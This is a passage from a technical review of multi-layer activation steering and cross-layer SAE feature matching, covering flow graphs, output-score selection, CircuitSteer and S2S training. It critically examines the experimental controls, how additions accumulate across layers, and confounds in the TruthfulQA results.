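| 18 | 14053 | Theoretical frameworks and conceptual models |
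| 18 | 1336 | Dark matter and astronomical phenomena |
| 20 | 4506 | Physical laws and scientific principles |
| 21 | 13226 | Quantum concepts and theories |
| 22 | 9002 | Models and their specifications |
| 22 | 15105 | Force and energy dynamics |
| 23 | 4086 | Forces and dynamics in physical systems |
| 24 | 7017 | Electromagnetic interactions and properties |
| 24 | 14548 | Particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

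The flow graphs ran from layer 0 to layer 25, and only the features whose descriptions stayed on the topic were kept. This should exclude unrelated matches, such as the family-relationships feature at the start of the particle-physics graph.

To change several features at once, they used the same rescaling as in their ablation experiment, summed over the chosen features:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i a_i\,d_i,$$

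where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Setting $r = 0$ removes the features, and a negative $r$ pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

The model then continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated every text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how directly it related to the topic (the behavioural score). With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total is

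$$(1 - \text{behavioural score}) \times \text{coherence}.$$

A text rated 1 for the topic and 4 for coherence scores (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64. The coherence rating covers grammar and clarity but not relevance to the prompt. A fluent paragraph about cooking would get full marks for coherence, so the score can't distinguish a model that discusses physics funding without naming any particles from one that no longer addresses the question.

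Laptev and colleagues compared three methods. The baseline changed only the ten starting features. The per-layer method changed the matched features at one layer $l$, and the cumulative method changed those at every layer from 0 to $l$. Both matched-feature methods beat the baseline across different values of $r$, and the cumulative method did better than the per-layer one. Laptev and colleagues plot the best scores against $r$ but don't list the values. They suggest that the additional features make the result less sensitive to the choice of strength.

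In the per-layer method, stronger suppression gave better scores but moved the best layer towards the start of the model. The paper attributes this to a larger $r$. But a larger $r$ strengthens the features in the formula, so here $r$ presumably stands for the size of the reduction.

Their explanation is that suppressing a feature at a single layer can require a large change, which may push the activations outside their usual range. Also suppressing the features that contribute to that feature can achieve the same effect with several smaller changes. They also hypothesize, based on self-repair, that if the topic disappears early, later layers can recover the general linguistic information that the intervention damaged.

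### What the comparison leaves open

The baseline's ten features are spread over seven layers. If Laptev and colleagues changed them all together, the gain over the baseline must come from having more features or better-placed ones, not from using several layers. The cumulative method does use more layers than the per-layer method, but it also makes more changes in total. At any layer $l$, it makes all the changes that the per-layer method makes, plus those at every earlier layer.

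The total score partly offsets this. It penalises incoherent text, and each method has its own best value of $r$, so comparing the methods at their best values is reasonably fair even if their total strengths differ. Comparing them at the same $r$ is not reasonably fair, because a method that changes more features may reach its full effect at a smaller value. This affects the claim about sensitivity, which depends on comparisons across values of $r$.

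Choosing the best layer also favours the matched features. The baseline has one result for each $r$, while the score for each other method can be the highest from up to 26 layers. If those scores differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would be about 0.1 above the average. The inflation would be smaller for the cumulative method because its settings overlap heavily.

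The experiment doesn't control for total strength, for example by rescaling each method's changes to the same combined length. It also doesn't control for persistence, which it could do by replacing the matched features with an equal number of features on the same topic that have no close match in neighbouring layers, or with random active features. Without this control, the result shows that changing more physics features suppresses physics better, but not that matching them across layers helps. The experiment also used only one topic and one prompt.

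Much of a steering vector's effect can come from its length rather than its direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with other directions rescaled to the same length. In one model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.665 for the vector for a different task.

### How repeated additions accumulate

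The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so an addition at layer 10 is still present when someone adds another at layer 11. Suppose one adds vectors along $n$ unit directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each at strength $a$, and every pair of directions has cosine similarity $c$. If no block cancels any of them, the squared length of the total is

$$\left\lVert a\sum_i u_i \right\rVert^2 = a^2\left(\sum_i u_i \cdot u_i + \sum_{i \ne j} u_i \cdot u_j\right) = a^2\left(n + n(n-1)c\right),$$

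and its length is $a\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$. With five layers, a strength of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, this is about 9.6. Five perpendicular directions would give 4.5, and a single addition would give 2.

Matching by cosine similarity therefore selects the directions that accumulate most. If only adjacent features have a similarity of 0.9, and similarity falls to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 at distances of two, three and four layers, the additions still have a total length of 9.2. Comparing five persistent features at strength 2 with one feature at strength 2 thus mostly compares a large addition with a small one. To match a single addition of length 2, each of the five would need a strength of about 0.42.

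This also limits the explanation that several small changes disturb the activations less than one large one. After the fifth addition, the stream has moved almost as far as it would after one addition of length 10. Small changes can therefore disturb less only in the blocks between the first and last additions, where the stream has only partly changed.

Steering vectors for the same behaviour tend to point in similar directions at different layers. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.65 among the most effective layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.61 in Aya-Expanse-8B, with values up to 0.92 for adjacent layers. One of their two strength schedules divides each vector's strength by $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of layers. If the vectors were perpendicular and equally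 long, their sum would then have the same length for any $K$. At a similarity of 0.65, five equally long vectors scaled this way would add up to 1.9 times the length of one unscaled vector.

The assumption that nothing cancels the additions may be wrong. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B worked better than layer 50 for studying how the model corrects steering because steering at an earlier layer leaves more computation for the correction. If this is right, early additions may partly disappear, and repeating them could be useful. Later blocks could also amplify an addition, so the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what reaches the output.

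The rescaling formula doesn't specify whether to measure activations with or without steering, and this affects how suppression accumulates across layers. Suppose a feature and its matches all have an activation of 4 and the same direction, and $r = 0$. If the activations are measured during steering, removing the feature at the first layer leaves little for the next layer to remove. But if they come from an unsteered run, five layers each subtract 4, leaving a component of −16 along that direction instead of 0.

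A flow graph has a related limitation in that it comes from fixed weights, so it doesn't change after the first intervention. *TopoSteer* (2026) describes a sequential procedure that avoids this by adding a vector at the best layer, rerunning the model with that vector in place, and then recalculating the remaining vectors and the scores for choosing the next layer. If a feature persists across layers, the recalculation might show that the first addition has already produced most of the intended effect.

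*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides some evidence that adding a vector at one well-chosen layer can replace adding vectors at many. It measures how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations, separating the change made at each layer from the change accumulated so far. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen for single-layer steering was the last one to make a large change, or the layer right after it. The accumulated change began to level off at about the same point. So the best single layer may be the one by which a prompt would normally have made most of its change.

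### Promoting a topic

To strengthen topics, Laptev and colleagues took four layer 12 features from earlier work by Chalnev and colleagues: anger and frustration, mental health issues, weddings and marriage, and religion and God. They extended a flow graph forwards and backwards from each one, up to the 0.5 cutoff for residual matches. They then added the decoder directions of the selected features at every token:

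$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i s_i\,d_i.$$

Here the strengths $s_i$ are fixed, so the amount added at a layer does not shrink when an earlier layer has already strengthened the topic. The accumulation formula therefore applies much more directly to strengthening a topic than to suppressing one.

Laptev and colleagues recognised that adding more features calls for less strength per feature. Besides a constant strength, they tried two schedules that reduce it with depth. The linear schedule goes from $s$ at the first layer of the graph to 1 at the last. The exponential schedule uses

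$$s' = s\,e^{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = -0.05,$$

for layer $l$. They chose the settings by reading a small batch of texts, and they also folded in the SAE thresholds, as in SAE Match.

The exponential schedule reduces the accumulation only slightly over a short chain. In the example with five directions, starting at layer 0 with a strength of 2, the total falls from 9.6 to 8.7. The schedules are a sensible way to distribute strength across layers, but they don't make the total equal to that of the single-layer method.

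The model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens, and GPT-4o mini again rated the text. The cumulative methods typically made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. Steering more strongly in any reasonable direction would probably do the same, so this result doesn't show whether using several layers helps in itself. The best layer for steering was sometimes not layer 12, where the starting features were.

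In a smaller experiment, Laptev and colleagues steered a model toward the topic "Research methodology and experimentation", starting from ten features in layers 12 to 25. Steering at layer 5 worked best, although none of the starting features were in that layer. A flow graph can therefore reveal a useful layer for steering that a search of feature descriptions missed. They caution that they didn't tune the settings properly.

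Those settings show how far the strengths can differ. The single-layer method used $s = 8$ with $\alpha = -0.05$, which gives a strength of 6.2 at layer 5. The cumulative method used $s = 3$ with $\alpha = -0.25$. If it added one feature per layer, all in the same direction, the total at layer 5 would be

$$3\sum_{l=0}^{5} e^{-0.25\,l} \approx 10.5.$$

So the method with the lower starting strength could steer more strongly in total, depending on how many features each layer had and how closely they aligned.

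### Fashion and the London feature

Laptev and colleagues also use flow graphs to explain unexpected results of steering. When Chalnev and colleagues steered towards the layer 12 London feature, they got text about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues connect this text with the feature's fashion-related ancestors in the flow graph. The graph also contains features for conferences at layers 17 and 18, and they propose that the graph as a whole refers to fashion and design exhibitions in London.

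The ancestors can explain the side effect only if the London direction still contains a fashion component. Steering at layer 12 can't activate features at earlier layers on the same token, because the model has already computed those layers. It can activate later features, so the conference features at layers 17 and 18 are a more direct route to text about exhibitions.

The graph may also not explain the steering result because Chalnev and colleagues used a vector designed to activate the London feature, which need not be that feature's own decoder direction. Even if the decoder direction had inherited a fashion component, their vector might not contain it.

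One could test the explanation by removing the London direction's component along the fashion ancestor, rescaling the remainder to the original length, and steering with it. If the model still wrote about London but no longer about fashion, the ancestor would be a good explanation. If it still wrote about fashion, the association would probably come from somewhere else.

The wedding graph has the same weakness. Its early features concern official meetings and agreements, and steering with the layer 12 feature produces more words about ceremonies. Laptev and colleagues connect the two, but weddings are ceremonies, so one would expect those words regardless of the early features. In both examples, the explanation came after the side effect was known. Predicting side effects from a set of flow graphs before steering, and counting how often the predictions were right, would be much stronger evidence.

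### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Tracing ancestors is one way to find features for steering. Arad and colleagues instead choose features by what they do to the output. They multiply a candidate's usual steering increment by a large factor (10) while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then look at the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes when projected onto the vocabulary, and take the one that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If this token has rank $k$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

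$$P = \left(1 - \frac{k}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}.$$

For any token with a noticeable probability, $k$ is much smaller than $|V|$, so the output score $S_{\mathrm{out}}$ is close to the rise in probability. A feature scores well if steering with it makes the model produce the words its direction suggests. The test takes one run of the model and needs no examples of the concept.

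Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens from Gemma 2 2B and 9B contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's set of 20. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Features with high output scores are more common in the later layers, but that explains only part of the gain. Among features in the later layers alone, filtering raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

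This measure is partly circular, since the output score and the count of steered words use the same 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues therefore also tested their selection on a public benchmark with 500 concepts at each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A language model rates the steered text for the concept, fluency and following instructions, and the score combines the three:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
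|---|---|---|
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's published SAE results (0.191 and 0.140). Relative to their own unfiltered results, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose feature failed the threshold, so some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult concepts. The averages for LoRA and prompting include those concepts. The debate has continued, with *Steering LLMs?* (2026) arguing that SAEs can outperform simple steering baselines.

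Other ways of ranking features have problems similar to those of selecting them by description. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering, and that related features with weaker statistics can be worth including.

Output scores and flow graphs can lead to conflicting choices of which layer to steer. Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in the first half of the model, yet the best layer for promoting research methodology was layer 5. The two results may be compatible, because an early feature could move a text towards a topic over many tokens without making its own top tokens likely to come next. But if a chain has both early and late features, the late ones may cause most of the effect.

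A useful test would be to calculate the output score of every feature in a flow graph, steer with only the highest-scoring one, and compare the result with steering the whole chain at the same coherence. If the single feature did equally well, the flow graph would be useful for finding it, but steering its copies too would add no benefit. Arad and colleagues tested only single features, leaving open how several combine.

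### One layer or several at similar fluency

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, provide a more controlled comparison of single-layer and multi-layer steering. They include contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between activations on contrasting examples, at one layer and at several. They vary its strength and only accept settings that keep the text's perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times a baseline. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so a high value usually means that the text has become incoherent. In five combinations of model and task, both versions had an acceptable setting:

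| Model | Behaviour to reduce | Reduction, one layer (relative perplexity) | Reduction, several layers (relative perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations of web text | 0.022 (1.02) | 0.070 (0.95) |
| | Anger | 0.046 (0.92) | 0.041 (0.92) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Toxic continuations of web text | 0.090 (0.58) | 0.114 (0.83) |
| | Toxic comments | 0.034 (0.57) | 0.060 (0.85) |
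| | Anger | 0.023 (0.94) | 0.038 (1.00) |

Steering several layers did better in four of the five comparisons. The best evidence is in the first row, where it reduced toxicity about three times as much at a similar perplexity. In the Llama toxicity results, the perplexities differ too much for a close comparison. A value well below 1 also isn't necessarily good, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Each evaluation used 100 prompts, so the small differences for anger may be due to chance.

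CAA doesn't use persistent features. Saadatinia and colleagues use them in a method that links two SAE features if both are active on the same input and their decoder directions are similar. They keep the links that are more common in examples of the target behaviour than in contrasting examples. They then average the decoder directions of the linked features at each layer and add each layer's average at that layer, steering all the layers at once. The links depend on activity as well as direction, unlike those in Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs. On Gemma, the SAEs come from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so linked features are six layers apart.

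This method reduced the behaviour more than multi-layer CAA in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, counting the three in which CAA had no acceptable setting. It was also the only one of the nine methods with an acceptable setting in all eight. But its advantage over other methods is less general than Saadatinia and colleagues claim, because at least one other method reduced the behaviour more in five of the eight combinations. For example, a method that steers individual attention heads reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for this method.

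The ablations by Saadatinia and colleagues come closest to the missing control for persistence. They report that fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours when they dropped or reversed the requirement that features have similar directions. Stronger total steering doesn't obviously explain the collapse, because aligned directions add up to more than unaligned ones at the same coefficient. However, the unaligned features may have needed a higher coefficient to have any effect. The result is moderate evidence that choosing features with similar directions at different layers helps, at least when steering all of them.

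Adding layers can also make steering worse. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered models' answers to yes-or-no questions about six persona traits. For the desire to create allies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target answer a probability of 81.2% without steering. Steering the one layer that worked best on average raised this to 90.3%, but steering the three that worked best on average, each at the same strength, lowered it to 80.6%. When they used the right answer to choose layers separately for each question, the probability rose from 91.4% with one layer to 98.1% with three. A predictor that chose layers from the question alone reached 97.1% with three. Steering several layers can therefore help considerably, but the layers that help depend on the input, whereas a flow graph built from weights is the same for every input.

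Most of the cases in which the text became incoherent involved the same trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a case as severe if steering raised perplexity by more than 100 points. When they did not reduce the strength per layer, they found 30 severe cases with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Accumulation probably contributed but doesn't fully explain these cases, because one method of choosing layers, which also changed the answers least, caused none at the same strengths.

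They also tried every set of three layers to find the best set for each question. On questions that left room for improvement, a third of the best sets for Llama and 61% for Aya included one of the bottom three layers, where steering did almost nothing, so these sets in effect steered fewer than three layers. Where the third layer had an effect, it added 7 to 8 percentage points.

Results from other methods are similarly mixed. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from changes to a model's weights, finds that steering at every layer helps some models but not others. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering at single layers, ranges of neighbouring layers and all layers, using the same range of strengths for each. Because additions accumulate across layers, comparing the best result from each choice of layers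 would be fairer than comparing results at the same strength.

The same coefficient can also steer with different strengths at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push from a given coefficient scales with the size of the activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. Matching vector lengths wouldn't fully solve this, since vectors of the same length can have different effects at different depths. Kaneko and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing steering methods when they change the model's output by the same amount.

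## Training each layer's features to predict the next layer's

SAE Match and flow graphs both look for matching features in dictionaries that already exist. Sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S), a method by Kaneko and colleagues, makes the matching part of training. Each layer's features learn to predict which features will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. On eight models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, this produced more concentrated links between layers and better steering, but the evidence that the links caused the better steering is weak.

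### From the output backwards

Each layer $t$ has an encoder that reads the residual stream $h^{(t)}$ entering the layer, and a decoder that predicts the stream leaving it:

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)},\, K\right), \qquad \hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

As in a TopK SAE, only the $K$ largest values stay active, but the decoder is trained to predict the layer's output for the vector instead of reconstructing the vector itself.

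The first training phase allows 64 active features and minimises the squared error of the predicted vector. No layer follows the last one, so it learns to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. Its loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the model's.

The second phase allows only 32 active features and starts at the last layer, again with the loss on the output. Kaneko and colleagues then freeze that layer's dictionary and train the layer before it to predict the frozen features. They continue in this way back to layer 0. At each step, the predicted vector passes through the next layer's frozen encoder, and the loss compares the result with the features that the real vector activates:

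$$\hat{z}^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)} \hat{h}^{(t+1)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)},\, K\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \left\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \right\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the real vector activates feature A at 4 and feature B at 2, while the predicted vector activates A at 3 and C at 1. The loss is $(3-4)^2 + (0-2)^2 + (1-0)^2 = 6$. An error in the predicted vector that changes none of the feature activations does not add to this loss, although it would have increased the loss in the first phase.

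The dictionaries are trained from the last layer to the first, so that the next layer's features are already final when a dictionary learns to predict them. This order also lets the last layer's features, which are chosen for their effect on the output, shape the features of every earlier layer. Training from the first layer to the last would make each dictionary predict features that change when the next layer is trained.

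S2S takes fairly little compute to train. On Gemma 2 2B, training took 12.3 hours on one GPU, compared with 8.2 for ordinary SAEs and 50 for end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the model's output. However, S2S goes through its billion tokens of training text twice, while the other methods do so only once.

### The correspondence matrix

To measure how closely two dictionaries are linked, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the next layer's encoder by the current layer's decoder:

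$$M^{(t)} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ is how much one unit of feature $i$ adds to feature $j$ in the next layer, before TopK selects the active features. Column $i$ lists all the links from feature $i$. The Top-5 ratio is the share of a column's total absolute value in its five largest entries, averaged over all features and all pairs of adjacent layers.

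For example, suppose that the next layer has only ten features and that two columns have these absolute values:

| | Five largest entries | Other five entries | Top-5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.08 each | 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.08 each | 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 |

Feature 1 has one clear successor and feature 2 has three equally strong ones, but their ratios are the same. A second measure, the effective rank, uses the entropy of the whole column to estimate how many features the links are spread over. It is 6.2 for feature 1 and 7.9 for feature 2. Both measures ignore sign, so a feature that suppresses another counts as linked to it.

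S2S had the highest Top-5 ratio on all eight models. On GPT-2 Small it reached 0.495, compared with 0.345 for crosscoders and 0.206 for ordinary SAEs. A single run on the larger Mistral-7B, without baselines, gave 0.32 after the first phase and 0.54 after the second.

All these ratios are surprisingly high for dictionaries of this size. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and 12,288 features per layer in this experiment. Suppose a feature has one perfect successor, with an inner product of 1, and the other encoder vectors have length 1 and random directions. Their inner products with the feature average only about 0.029 in magnitude, but they add up to about 354, so the Top-5 ratio is below 0.5%. Real features aren't random, but with 16 times as many features as dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular.

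One possible explanation is that the encoder vectors differ greatly in length, since training fixes only the lengths of the decoder directions. A few next-layer features with very long encoder vectors would then top every column, making the ratio high even though all the features had the same "successors". Counting how many different features appear as top targets would show whether this happens.

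Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that S2S trains for a high score, so a high score mainly confirms that the training worked. They ran three controls to find out what else could produce one.

The first control, on GPT-2 Large, starts from the same first phase and follows the same schedule as S2S but keeps the dense vector as its target. Its Top-5 ratio was 0.314, against 0.545 for S2S, so neither the extra training nor the stricter limit on active features explains the difference. S2S left slightly more of the next vector's variance unexplained, 14.2% against 13.7% for the control.

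The identity control is untrained and uses the current layer's vector as its prediction of the next layer's. It shows how much of the link between layers comes from the residual stream changing slowly. Kaneko and colleagues measured how well a linear regression predicts the next layer's pre-TopK encoder values from the current layer's. On average, the identity control explained 32% of the variance and S2S explained 59%. Ordinary SAEs averaged about 31%, so the similarity of adjacent vectors could account for their entire score.

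A third control learns to map one layer's features to the next layer's without predicting a vector in between. It had the highest Top-5 ratio, 0.766, but explained no more variance than the identity control. Its predictions changed the model's output almost as much as the identity control's did (a KL divergence of 0.185 versus 0.208, compared with 0.048 for S2S). Concentrated links are therefore easy to produce and don't by themselves show that a dictionary has captured anything the model uses.

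*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related way to train for concentrated links. It trains one SAE on an MLP block's input and another on its output, and penalises the number of input features that affect each output feature. The penalty uses the derivatives of the block's actual computation, which can vary from input to input, whereas the correspondence matrix has one fixed value for each pair of features and leaves out the effect of TopK.

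### Predictable without persisting

S2S rewards a feature for predicting the next layer's features, whether or not they include the same feature. If a "Copenhagen" feature in one layer reliably activates a "Denmark" feature in the next, the loss is low and the link is strong. The two features have different meanings, but they might be active on the same tokens and so pass the same-activity test of persistence.

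Kaneko and colleagues followed the strongest links through several layers of GPT-2 Large and found examples of different outcomes. The last column gives each link's share of the total for its source feature:

| Outcome | Example | Share of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Positive evaluations such as "excellent performance", layers 14 to 17 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 |
| Splits | Speech, into what someone said and who said it | 0.22 and 0.18 |
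| Merges | Two features for attribution, into one | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| Fades | Local syntax | From 0.17 down to 0.07 |

Only the first of these is persistence in the ordinary sense. Features that split or merge are still predictable, and the Top-5 ratio counts their links in the same way. Counting these links is useful for tracing how a model transforms information, but it means the ratio can't be used to estimate how many features persist.

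The regression on encoder values is even weaker evidence that features persist. Those values are linear functions of the residual stream, so one layer's values can together predict the next layer's even if no single feature has a counterpart there.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small but more relevant test, which compared the features' meanings. They took 50 features from layer 17 and had one language model describe each feature and its strongest successor. A second language model, which didn't know which method had produced a pair, judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. The descriptions matched for 72% of the S2S pairs, 48% of the pairs from end-to-end SAEs and 2% of random S2S pairs. The low rate for random pairs makes it unlikely that all features share a few successors with long encoder vectors, so the high Top-5 ratios are harder to explain.

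The same check suggests that more than a quarter of the strongest S2S links connect different concepts, though some of these mismatches may come from faulty descriptions. Kaneko and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it doesn't include human judgements or complete causal traces of a feature through the layers. A more direct test would be to remove a feature and check whether its predicted successor disappears, as Laptev and colleagues did with predecessors.

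S2S could also miss features that do persist. The dictionary is unlikely to include a leftover feature that the residual stream carries along but that helps predict neither the output nor the next layer's chosen features. That would be an advantage for someone who wants to filter out unused repetition. Kaneko and colleagues do not claim that everything the second phase discards is irrelevant to the output.

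### Steering at an equal change in the output

To steer with S2S, Kaneko and colleagues calculate how much more active each feature is on positive examples than on negative ones. They then add $\alpha$ times these differences to the feature activations at every layer while the model runs.

The same $\alpha$ can have a strong effect with one dictionary and a weak effect with another. Matching vector lengths wouldn't solve this, because the output may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another, even at the same layer.

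Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why it is better to match the change in the output. Suppose one adds a vector $v$ at a small strength $c$. The resulting KL divergence $\kappa$ and the change in a behaviour score $s$ are approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction and $\nabla s$ is the direction that raises the score fastest. Take two vectors of length 1. For the first, $v^\top F v$ is 4 and $v^\top \nabla s$ is 2. For the second, they are 1 and 1.5. At a strength of 0.1, the first vector raises the score by 0.20 and the second by only 0.15, so the first looks better. But it changes the output four times as much (0.02 compared with 0.005). Doubling the second vector's strength brings it to the same 0.02, and it then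 raises the score by 0.30.

Kaneko and colleagues therefore set each method's strength separately so that steering changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token. They compared S2S with seven other methods, all reimplemented in the same code. To measure sentiment steering, they had the model continue a sentence for 50 tokens and scored the continuation with a classifier. They report the change in the probability of "positive", averaged over steering up and steering down. For truthfulness, they report the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception.

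The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small. Output divergence is how much the model's output changes when a method's reconstruction or prediction replaces the real vector at one layer, without steering. The ablation effect is the further change from removing the one to eight most active features.

| Method | Top-5 ratio | Sentiment | Truthfulness | Output divergence | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
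| Shared encoder | 0.185 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| SAE | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| TopK SAE | 0.245 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Transcoder | 0.268 | 0.131 | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.298 | 0.155 | 0.312 | 0.058 | 0.164 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.315 | 0.146 | 0.284 | 0.073 | 0.139 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 0.149 | 0.293 | 0.066 | 0.152 |
| S2S | 0.495 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.056 | 0.192 |

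Across all eight models, S2S steered best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than every other method in 12. The exception was sentiment on Pythia-160M, where end-to-end SAEs did slightly better (0.158 compared with 0.152). The ranking was the same when Kaneko and colleagues allowed an output change of 0.01 or 0.10 nats. On average, S2S also had lower output divergence than end-to-end SAEs (0.048 compared with 0.052) and a larger ablation effect (0.216 compared with 0.185), with one exception on each measure.

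The larger ablation effect means that the output depends more on the few most active features, and not only because those features are large. On GPT-2 Large, removing the most active S2S features changed the output 1.52 times as much as removing other active features of matched magnitude, compared with 1.37 times for end-to-end SAEs. This test measures only the change in output, so it can't show whether a feature acts through the successor that the correspondence matrix predicts.

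Matching the output change makes the steering comparison much fairer than matching $\alpha$, but it doesn't account for every unwanted effect of an intervention. Kaneko and colleagues measure the change on text from the task itself, so some of what they measure is the change they want. Luo and colleagues match it on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, which comes closer to measuring side effects. With the S2S procedure, two methods could change the output equally on film reviews but have very different effects on arithmetic.

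The comparison also starts after the dictionaries have altered the model. Running GPT-2 Large through S2S at every layer without steering ($\alpha = 0$) changed the output by 0.083 nats, more than the 0.05 that steering then added. Perplexity rose by 6.8%, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell by 2.2 points. An ordinary transcoder did worse on all three measures, so counting these effects wouldn't favour the baselines, but a model steered this way undergoes both changes.

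The truthfulness results need the most caution. S2S raised accuracy by 31 to 55 points, with the smallest gain on Pythia-160M and the largest on Gemma 2 2B. These are large gains for such a small change in the output. However, Kaneko and colleagues used the original multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be guessed without seeing the question. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% this way. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

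The steering vector comes from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, so it could easily pick up such differences in style. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a later version of the benchmark that reduces this problem by giving each question two answers of similar length and format. Running S2S on that version would show how much of the gain comes from truthfulness. All the methods could benefit from the same differences in style, so their ranking may still be informative, but it might reflect how well they steer style.

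On GPT-2 Small, S2S scores 3.5 points higher than end-to-end SAEs on truthfulness, a difference of about six of the 163 test questions. The significance tests compare five training runs with different seeds, all scored on these same questions. They show that the difference is stable across retrained dictionaries, but not that it would hold on new questions.

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks in English and did not test adversarial prompts, long texts or a different kind of data. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows why such tests matter. Raj chose the strengths of ordinary steering vectors so that scores on three benchmarks of general ability fell by no more than a set amount, then froze those strengths. Some of these interventions still harmed abilities that he hadn't protected, and the effects carried over unevenly to free-form text.

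The comparison also covers only sparse dictionaries, leaving out both prompting and steering with a simple difference of activations. *Steering LLMs?* found that even well-selected SAE features steered less effectively than a prompt on a public benchmark.

### Correspondence or training on the output

The S2S steering procedure does not use the correspondence matrix. It adds each layer's differences at that layer without checking whether the features are linked, whereas flow-graph steering chooses features by their links. If correspondence helps S2S to steer, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by making the additions at one layer more consistent with those at the next.

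End-to-end SAEs are the best evidence that training features to preserve the model's output matters more than training them to predict the next layer's features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced them to find features that affect what the model does. An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce a vector, including parts that have little influence on the output. An end-to-end SAE puts its reconstruction back into the frozen model and learns to keep the final probabilities the same. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, it needed about 28 active features per token to preserve the model's predictions as well as an ordinary SAE did with 69.

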